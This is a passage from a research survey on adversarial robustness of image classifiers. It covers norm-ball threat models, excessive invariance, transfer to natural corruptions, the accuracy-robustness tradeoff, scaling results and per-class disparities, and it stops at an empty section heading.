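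In the exact version, computed from the true class boundaries, a change of class always scores above 1, so a perfect classifier passes the test with a limit of 1 and accuracy never conflicts with robustness. But Muthukumar and colleagues also prove that a classifier that fails the test anywhere must misclassify some input. Passing at every possible input therefore means making no errors, which describes the final goal more than an intermediate target. In the rose-hip example, the estimated version gave the saturation change a score of 0.38, the noise 0.82, the blur 1.30 and the change of class 3.16. The order is right, but a limit of 1 would wrongly exclude the blur.

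For the larger test, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 common corruptions (30 kinds at five strengths) to 5,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged each corruption's score. For label-changing perturbations, they used the difference between two images of different classes. Many corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ norm as these label-changing perturbations, so no ℓ∞ radius could include most of the corruptions and exclude the label-changing perturbations. A limit on projected displacement could do both. Strong weather and digital corruptions scored high, and the researchers note that these remove most of the information in the image.

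This is an easy version of the problem. Replacing a whole photograph is the most drastic way to change its class, and projected displacement is built from differences between whole photographs. Small edits that change the class, such as painting over a small object, are harder cases, and averages over 5,000 images give little information about them.

DreamSim, a neural network tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike, separated the two groups about as well as projected displacement did. But projected displacement needs no pre-trained vision model or human ratings, so researchers can use it for tasks where even experts find similarity hard to rate. The perturbations whose projected displacement is under a given limit also form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. An attack algorithm that leaves the set can therefore return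 to the nearest permitted point, as projected gradient descent does with a norm ball. The corresponding sets for DreamSim are not convex, and attackers can fool neural similarity measures as they fool classifiers.

Projected displacement does not account for which part of the picture matters. In one example, a corruption confined to the background scored 1.4 and another confined to the object scored 0.68, the reverse of what a user would want. When Muthukumar and colleagues added a mask that marked the object, the background corruption scored 0 and the object corruption scored 1.78. They also tried weighting the classes by their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that confusing a foxhound with a fire engine would count for more than confusing it with a wolfhound. Distance in meaning is at best a rough proxy for harm, because a red traffic light and a green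 one are close in meaning but confusing them is dangerous.

Finally, they retested six ImageNet models from RobustBench, allowing only perturbations that satisfied both an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 and a limit on projected displacement. Robust accuracy rose for every model, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for the one that had ranked last. They took this as a sign that the new limit removes label-changing perturbations. However, removing perturbations from the permitted set cannot lower robust accuracy, whichever ones are removed. Their attack also searched the ℓ∞ ball and then moved the result into the smaller set, which may miss better attacks. The change in ranking is more informative, because the last-placed model overtook another, which shows that the choice of permitted set can affect which of two classifiers looks more robust.

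### When the ball contains another class

A norm ball can also contain inputs with different true labels, contrary to the assumption that the label is constant within it. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout such a ball counts as fully robust there, even though it misclassifies some of the inputs. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this failure excessive invariance. An invariance adversarial example changes the true class without changing the classifier's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

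They tested the assumption on MNIST, the one image task on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at large radii. Their program took a digit, searched the training set for digits of other classes, rotated and shifted these slightly, and picked the closest match. It then altered the original to look more like that match, within the permitted distance. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

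The program changed people's answer for 55 of 100 digits by altering about 26 of each image's 784 pixels. When it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 (an ℓ∞ limit), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, it succeeded on 21 of 100, and at 0.4 on 37. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand, and at a limit of 0.4 these edits changed people's answer 88% of the time. Both limits were standard in research on MNIST defences, so the assumption behind them, that changes within the limit don't alter the correct label, was false.

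The defended networks misclassified these digits more often than an undefended one did. Among the successful attacks at 0.3, the undefended network matched the human labels 33% of the time. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept 89% accuracy under attack at that radius, never matched them. The counts are small, since the program had fooled people on only about twenty digits, but the undefended network also matched the human labels more often at 0.4 and on the digits with few altered pixels.

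One certified defence has a proven accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof is valid, but the classifier should have changed its answers on these images.

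Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain why such networks still do well on ordinary test digits. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the class in a curated dataset but has almost nothing to do with it in the world at large. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99 can flip the sign of the first number but not the second, so training for robustness at that radius favours a classifier that uses only the second. That classifier's robust accuracy on the curated data is nearly perfect. But changing the first number from +0.5 to −0.1, a perturbation of size 0.6, changes the true class without changing the classifier's answer.

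MNIST is tidy in this way because its digits are centred and straightened. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, but it would be a poor clue for digits written on an envelope. Rotating and shifting the digits during training weakened such clues and brought the networks closer to the human labellers, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

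Training at a smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. Training also made networks miss changes of class beyond the training radius, where it gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 was more likely than an undefended one to miss changes of class at 0.3 and above, while a network trained at 0.3 had very little robustness at 0.4.

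They also proved that fully repairing the norm is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A complete repair would be a distance measure under which every image of the same class as x is closer to x than any image of another class. With such a measure, labelling each new image like its nearest known example would classify every image correctly. Projected displacement has the same problem, because computing it exactly requires the true class boundaries.

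The evidence for natural photographs consists of illustrative examples. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 perturbation of size 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They cite other researchers who made a cat look like a shower-curtain print at an ℓ∞ size of 16/255, and who reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images at 25/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is well below these sizes, so the argument is strongest against attempts to increase the radius, such as defences that have aimed for 32/255. It also counts against ℓ2 balls in pictures with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change. For example, a classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size will fail to register a distant pedestrian appearing in a driving scene, even without an attacker.

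### Defences tested outside their own ball

If a classifier resists small changes because it has learned to recognise objects more as people do, it should also resist other changes that people ignore. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks at its own radius of 0.3. They let the attack set background pixels to any value, counting a pixel as background if it was more than two steps from a bright part of the digit. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digit was unchanged and still readable.

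A cruder test worked nearly as well. It consisted of drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle and trying again if the network still classified the image correctly. The median number of tries before an error was six, and the test required no knowledge of the network's parameters or training data.

The network had never trained on such changes, so Gilmer and colleagues found the result unsurprising. It shows that the defence did not protect against these changes, but not that it made the network worse. More important for the argument, the altered images were so far from the originals in every ℓp norm that a ball large enough to include them would also include images of other digits. Training on ever larger balls would therefore make the network excessively invariant before the balls were large enough to include these harmless backgrounds.

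Robustness in one norm may not carry over to another either. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all values. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 size of about 96. An ℓ1 limit of 10 is much smaller, but it allows ten values to change from 0 to 1, and ℓ∞ training at 8/255 never includes changes that large. Gilmer and colleagues cite an attack by Sharma and Chen that broke the same MNIST defence with small perturbations in other norms.

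Estimates of the typical loss are less reliable. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench in several norms and reported large drops, but it described the headline figure in two incompatible ways. It also lists several budgets for each norm and does not make clear which ones enter the averages. One of the ℓ∞ budgets is 0.3, more than nine times the radius at which the models were meant to be robust, so failure there would be unsurprising. Talluri also summarises an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing when scored on the worst attack. Any such score depends heavily on the strongest attack the testers include, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

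### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Transfer to natural perturbations is better in some cases, and geometry explains one of them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, below one half. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

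d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

with Φ⁻¹ as in the formula for randomized smoothing. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image lies much further away, at 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. An error rate of one in a hundred under large random noise thus implies an error more than twenty times closer, for anyone who searches for it. Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found most images close to the predicted line.

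If the two quantities are linked, moving the boundary away from clean images should also reduce errors in noise, and on CIFAR-10 it did. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a network trained on images with mild Gaussian noise. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark. Some of the accuracies, averaged over five corruption strengths, are below.

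| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
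| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise, glass blur and compression, but did considerably worse than ordinary training in fog and at low contrast. With these two corruptions at their strongest, it lowered accuracy from 77% to 44% in fog and from 86% to 55% at low contrast. Ford and colleagues left the cause to later work. It may be a mild form of excessive invariance. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels that reveal the object, and adversarial training may have taught the network to ignore small differences.

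The adversarially trained network scored 4.6 points higher overall than the ordinary network, but the ranking depends on the mix of corruptions. If every image had either shot noise or fog, at the benchmark's mix of strengths, the ordinary network would be more accurate if more than about 57% of the images had fog. Plain noise training scored slightly higher overall than adversarial training and takes much less computation than searching for the worst perturbation of every image, so the average score doesn't justify the extra computation.

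On MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy even under noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, accuracy was 97% for the ordinary network and 78% for the adversarially trained one. With pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels, it was 81% and 28%. This is probably because the adversarially trained network seems to have learned a shortcut that Ford and colleagues describe, a threshold that turns each pixel black or white. If the threshold is at 0.5, no change of up to 0.3 can push a black or white pixel across it, so the network resists the perturbations it was trained against. Gaussian noise, however, pushes about one black pixel in twenty across. Random warping of the digits was an exception, with accuracy of 93% for the adversarially trained network and 90% for the ordinary one.

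Ford and colleagues could not repeat the comparison on ImageNet, because no openly available ImageNet model was then robust enough. They did find that scores on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the benchmark, can be misleading because its images are saved as JPEGs. A network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on the strongest Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published JPEGs with the same kind of noise. People can hardly see the effect of the compression, and no one chose it to fool the network, yet it reduced accuracy far more than many larger changes did.

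Croce and colleagues later compared many more models. On CIFAR-10-C, networks trained against ℓp perturbations tended to do significantly better than ordinary ones, especially those trained in the ℓ2 norm. Among the robust models, higher robust accuracy also went with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and on CINIC-10, which includes images from another source. But the models with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, so the correlation doesn't show whether they did better because they were more robust or because they were better classifiers in general.

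### New photographs and consecutive video frames

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, devised a way to separate them. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including sets of unedited photographs collected differently from ImageNet. Among ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly. They fitted a curve to this relation and defined *effective robustness* as the number of points by which a model lies above it:

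effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the model's score on the original test set

A model can gain on this measure just by getting worse on the original test set. Taori and colleagues therefore added *relative robustness*, which is how much the robust training changes a given network's accuracy on the new images. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

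On new collections of photographs, models designed to resist adversarial perturbations, noise or other artificial changes mostly lay on the same curve as ordinary models. On one of the smaller collections, which consisted of frames from YouTube videos, some models trained against ℓp perturbations lay above the curve.

Consecutive video frames were a fairer test of ℓp-trained models, because they differ by small changes that people barely notice, much like the perturbations in a norm ball. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame in a neighbourhood of twenty. On two video datasets, ℓp-trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, meaning that they lost less accuracy from frame to frame than ordinary models of similar accuracy would have. This supports defenders of ℓp training, because it shows that the benefit carries over to small natural changes.

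Relative robustness, however, was negative. Among networks of one standard design, ResNet-50, those with ℓp training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frame than those without it in the first dataset, and 0.7 points less accurate in the second. Their answers varied less between frames, but not by enough to make up for their lower starting accuracy.

Training on larger and more varied image collections was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several kinds of natural shift. One network trained with 300 million additional images had high accuracy and gained 2.4 and 7.4 points on the video datasets. Another network trained on the same images fell slightly below the curve for new photographs, so quantity alone was not enough. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and later methods may transfer better. For a camera whose main hazards are new places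 and changing views, the results support prioritising varied photographs over ℓp training.

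## Theory and benchmarks on the accuracy cost of worst-case training

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and the drop tends to grow with the perturbation radius. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii and compared them with a network trained in the standard way (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018).

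| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that radius | Ordinary network's robust accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

At the usual radius of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified about 80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 92% for the ordinary network. Training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered images at the same radius raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training images are scarce, probably because the altered copies serve as extra data. Tsipras and colleagues found this with small samples of MNIST digits, but the benefit shrank and then became a loss as they added images.

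If worst-case training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, a system that is seldom attacked will be less accurate on almost everything it sees. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) note in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a self-driving car will mostly see ordinary street signs. If robustness always reduces accuracy, the car's designer may be tempted to do without robustness. So it matters whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable or only reflects the data and methods researchers have used so far.

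### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which the loss of accuracy is provably unavoidable. Each input has d + 1 numerical features and belongs to a class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small and positive.

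With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, because most of the noise cancels. The sign of that average matches the class 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak features.

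An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Their average then predicts the correct class only about 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't flip x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is 4.9 points lower than that of the weak-feature average.

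A classifier faces this choice however it combines the features. In 5% of unaltered inputs, x₁ points to the wrong class while the weak features point to the right one. In the other 95%, x₁ is right, and the attack creates the same kind of conflict by making the weak features point to the wrong class. The two kinds of conflicting input look identical, so a classifier's accuracy on the attacked ones equals its error rate on the unaltered ones.

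Suppose its clean accuracy is 99%. Even if all its errors fall on the 5% of inputs that conflict, it gets at most one in five of those wrong. Under attack, it therefore gets at most one in five of the conflicting inputs right, and they now make up 95% of the data. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. In general,

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 9.5% at 99.5% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%.

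The theorem requires ε to be at least 2η, so that the attacker can fully disguise the weak features. It also requires p to be below 1, since a perfectly reliable x₁ would allow perfect standard and robust accuracy. The theorem holds for every classifier, including one whose designer knows the exact distribution, so neither more data nor better training would remove the tradeoff.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples, though it allows that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. With the numbers above, an attacked input of class +1 can have x₁ = +1 and weak features that average −0.03. In unaltered data, that value of x₁ would favour class +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak features would favour class −1 by about 66 million to 1, so an input with these features would almost certainly belong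 to class −1. The robust classifier's answer of +1 counts as correct only because the construction keeps the original label after the attack. Keeping the label is reasonable if the weak features stand for pixel patterns that people ignore, but not if they stand for the visible shape of the object.

### Ordinary error and error near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, into two parts:

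robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some change of size ε or less. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has 10% natural error and 30% boundary error, which add up to a robust error of 40%.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" splits robust error into natural error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that are classified correctly but can be flipped by a perturbation. Reducing one can increase the other. In the paper's example, inputs are points on a line divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but each point lies within ε of a neighbouring strip, so its robust error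 is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. The classifier that ignores its input therefore has higher robust accuracy than the one that is always right. However, the perturbations in this example can change an input's true class, so the result is partly due to the choice of radius.

Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

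E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the network's output for an image and its output for the worst perturbation found nearby, and the weight 1/λ sets how much this consistency counts. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, gave these results:

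| Weight on consistency (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, the same range of weights changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task.

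The consistency term does not use the true label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images and the robust network learns from those labels. This would reduce the loss of accuracy if it comes from a shortage of data, but not if the task resembles the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

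### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues argue that common image datasets do not resemble the theoretical examples in which robustness reduces accuracy. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. After they set aside a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, the smallest distances were several times the usual attack radius.

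| Dataset | Attack radius ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes, such as dog and bird) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If classes are more than 2ε apart, balls of radius ε around images of different classes do not overlap. Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate and robust classifier then exists, and their proof constructs one. It finds the image closest to the input, among all images that could occur in any class, and chooses that image's class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between classes is 0.212, or 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker moves a cat image by 8 steps, it is still at most 8 steps from the cats and at least 46 from every other class, so the classifier still chooses "cat".

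The constructed task does not meet this condition. Its classes overlap because normal distributions have no outer limit, and its attacker can shift the weak features by the full distance between the two classes' averages. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

Their measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem, because the theorem covers every image that could occur and the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and the constructed task shows how large it can be. Suppose 50,000 inputs are drawn from that task, using the numbers above. Any two inputs of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because a large difference could arise in any of 10,000 noisy features. That is more than 60 times ε, so the sample easily passes the separation test.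 A classifier that memorised the sample could be accurate and robust on it, but on fresh inputs the limit of 19% robust accuracy at 99% clean accuracy would still apply.

Two CIFAR-10 images can also be 54 steps apart in ℓ∞ distance when only one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, so this distance is a poor measure of how different they look. Large distances between dataset images also don't guarantee that the ball around each image contains only one class. MNIST digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, but Tramèr and colleagues turned some digits into others by changing pixel values by at most 0.3. The altered digits were not in the dataset, so they did not affect the measured distance.

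Mangal and colleagues extend the existence argument to certified robustness, using a theorem by Leino. For any separated distribution, there is an accurate and robust classifier that a very simple calculation can certify. It gives each class a score, and the certified radius is

r = Δ / K

where Δ is the lead of the highest score over the next, and K is the fastest rate at which the scores can change with distance. With a lead of 0.3 and a maximum rate of 5, the radius is 0.06. For a typical network this calculation is too cautious, because the scores near a given image may change much more slowly than the maximum. Leino's classifier has the same rate everywhere, so the calculation gives the exact distance to the nearest change of answer.

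Mangal and colleagues caution that such a classifier may be hard to learn, because approximating it with a standard network takes more capacity than learning one that is robust but not certifiable. They also accept that a trade-off is unavoidable when classes are not separated, but doubt that robustness is a sensible aim in that case, since two nearly identical inputs could have different correct labels.

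### Existence, data and training

The dispute involves three claims: that no classifier is both accurate and robust, that the available data are not enough to identify one, and that current training methods fail to find one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none exists for their constructed task and suggested the same may be true of real images. Yang and colleagues made a good case that one exists for the images in standard datasets, but a classifier must also work on new images.

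Experiments suggest that much of the accuracy lost with adversarial training comes from poor generalization to new images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its 50,000 training images. On test images, these fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell much less, from 100% on training images to 93.8% on test images.

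Too little data could explain this. The Tsipras and Yang papers both cite work by Schmidt and others on a simple task in which robust classification needs far more examples than ordinary classification, although enough data would eventually allow both. Inadequate training methods could also explain it. Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. On SVHN, with one setting of TRADES, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% with no additional images, so part of the apparent trade-off came from flawed training.

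Better methods may still have a limit in practice. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and others in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes far more computation to find than one that is merely accurate. Its existence doesn't help an operator choosing a classifier today, but it matters for a research programme, because more data and better methods can reduce an accuracy loss that comes from a lack of either.

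### What larger networks and more data have achieved

The loss on CIFAR-10 has fallen substantially. The results below are for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method, 2017 | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 56.4% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who set a record at the time in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used AutoAttack, as RobustBench does, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the two earlier methods with less varied attacks, so the table may understate the progress.

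Both accuracies rose, so the 2019 networks had not reached the best available compromise between them. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still about 6 points below that of the best ordinary classifiers, which score nearly 100%. The network misclassifies one unaltered image in 16, even after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. Because training uses a ten-step attack, each training step also takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

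The accuracy loss can be smaller on easier tasks. On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues trained a TRADES network with 92.3% clean accuracy and 79.9% robust accuracy, compared with 93.5% and 7.9% for an ordinary network. Clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower, but the dataset has only a few broad classes and the perturbation radius was 0.005, about a third of the radius RobustBench uses for the full ImageNet.

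To find out whether scale alone could close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss, one of which, for data of perfect quality, is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images, while the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

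The formulas also showed that earlier record-holders used computing power inefficiently because their networks were too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance with present methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network took over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across a nearly billionfold increase in computation. A better training method could make the estimate obsolete, and the level of the plateau depends on the formula they chose.

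### Errors that people make too

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the predicted limit came from the networks or from the test. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already got wrong without the attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. GPT-4 labelled only the attacked versions.

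The team members' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. They also mislabelled some of the originals, so the perturbations explain much, but not all, of the shortfall.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked images invalid because too few labellers could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of that class. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

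Tramèr and colleagues' examples for natural photographs exceeded the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, but these attacks stayed within it and still made about 7% of the test images invalid. The exact share is uncertain because the study had only three human labellers, all from the research team, and because CIFAR-10 images are so small that a few pixels can matter a great deal. Still, the attacked images show that the assumption of a constant label can fail within the usual limit.

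The problem may grow as networks become more robust. Tsipras and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at ordinary networks look like noise, while those aimed at robust networks tend to add recognisable features of another class. They used much larger radii to make this visible. If more of the attacks that still succeed against a robust network change what the picture shows, further gains in robust accuracy will increasingly reward the network for ignoring real changes. The last ten points of robust accuracy would then be a poor target even if reaching them did not reduce clean accuracy.

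This also qualifies the existence argument, because the classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would give the invalid images the dataset's label, which people looking at them would reject.

### How the loss falls on different classes

Average accuracy can also hide a large loss in one class. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each class.

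| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Increase (points) | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |

Adversarial training added more than five times as many errors per hundred cat images as per hundred car images, and it gave cat images much less protection. The average clean error, 15.5%, is a poor estimate for either class. Both classes' error rates roughly tripled, but the number of added errors matters more than the ratio for counting accidents. Xu and colleagues saw similar disparities with another network design, on SVHN, with ℓ2 training and with randomized smoothing.

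They explain the effect with two normally distributed classes, an easy one that is compact and a hard one that is more spread out. Suppose each input is a single number. The easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the classifier chooses the hard class above some threshold. Average clean error is lowest with a threshold of −0.34. If an attacker with ε = 1 can push every input one unit towards the other class, average robust error is lowest with a threshold of 0.24.

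| | Threshold −0.34 (ordinary) | Threshold 0.24 (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, easy class | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Clean error, hard class | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Robust error, easy class | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Robust error, hard class | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average robust error | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The attack brings many inputs from the compact class close to the old threshold, so moving the threshold fixes more errors in that class than it adds in the spread-out class. The average improves by 2.3 points, but the hard class becomes less accurate and less robust, so a better average does not guarantee an improvement in each class. Real networks can adjust more than a single threshold, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment adversarial training reduced the robust error of every class in the table from 100%.

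Xu and colleagues give the example of a road-sign recogniser that performs well overall but is inaccurate and easily fooled on a few signs. They propose Fair Robust Learning, which minimises average robust error while limiting how far any class's clean or robust error may exceed the average. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) aims to balance both the classes attacked images come from and the classes the network mistakes them for, and reports a significant improvement. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviews several such methods and still judges the disparities between classes unsatisfactory.

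These methods aim for similar error rates across classes, which may not be what safety requires. Someone using a classifier to steer a car would accept it often confusing cats with dogs if it missed a few fewer pedestrians. Reporting both accuracies for each class would at least show whether worst-case training has shifted errors from other classes to pedestrians.

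## Tests of complete systems: when a wrong label causes harm

The harm a car does by failing to detect a pedestrian depends on where the pedestrian is. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that misses someone 500 metres ahead. The car needs a minute to cover that distance and will take many more pictures on the way, so the error is very unlikely to matter. Yet common accuracy measures count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. The paper concludes that these measures make a network look less safe than it is. They can also make a network look safer than it is, because a network that misses 1% of pedestrians, all of them nearby, gets the same score as one that misses 1%, all of them distant.

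Robust accuracy also scores each image separately. It doesn't account for whether errors occur in a row, how far away the object is, or what the vehicle does next. Harm also depends on the setting. *Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a workshop, gives the example of a robot that spills water. The spill matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

### From a misread sign to a collision

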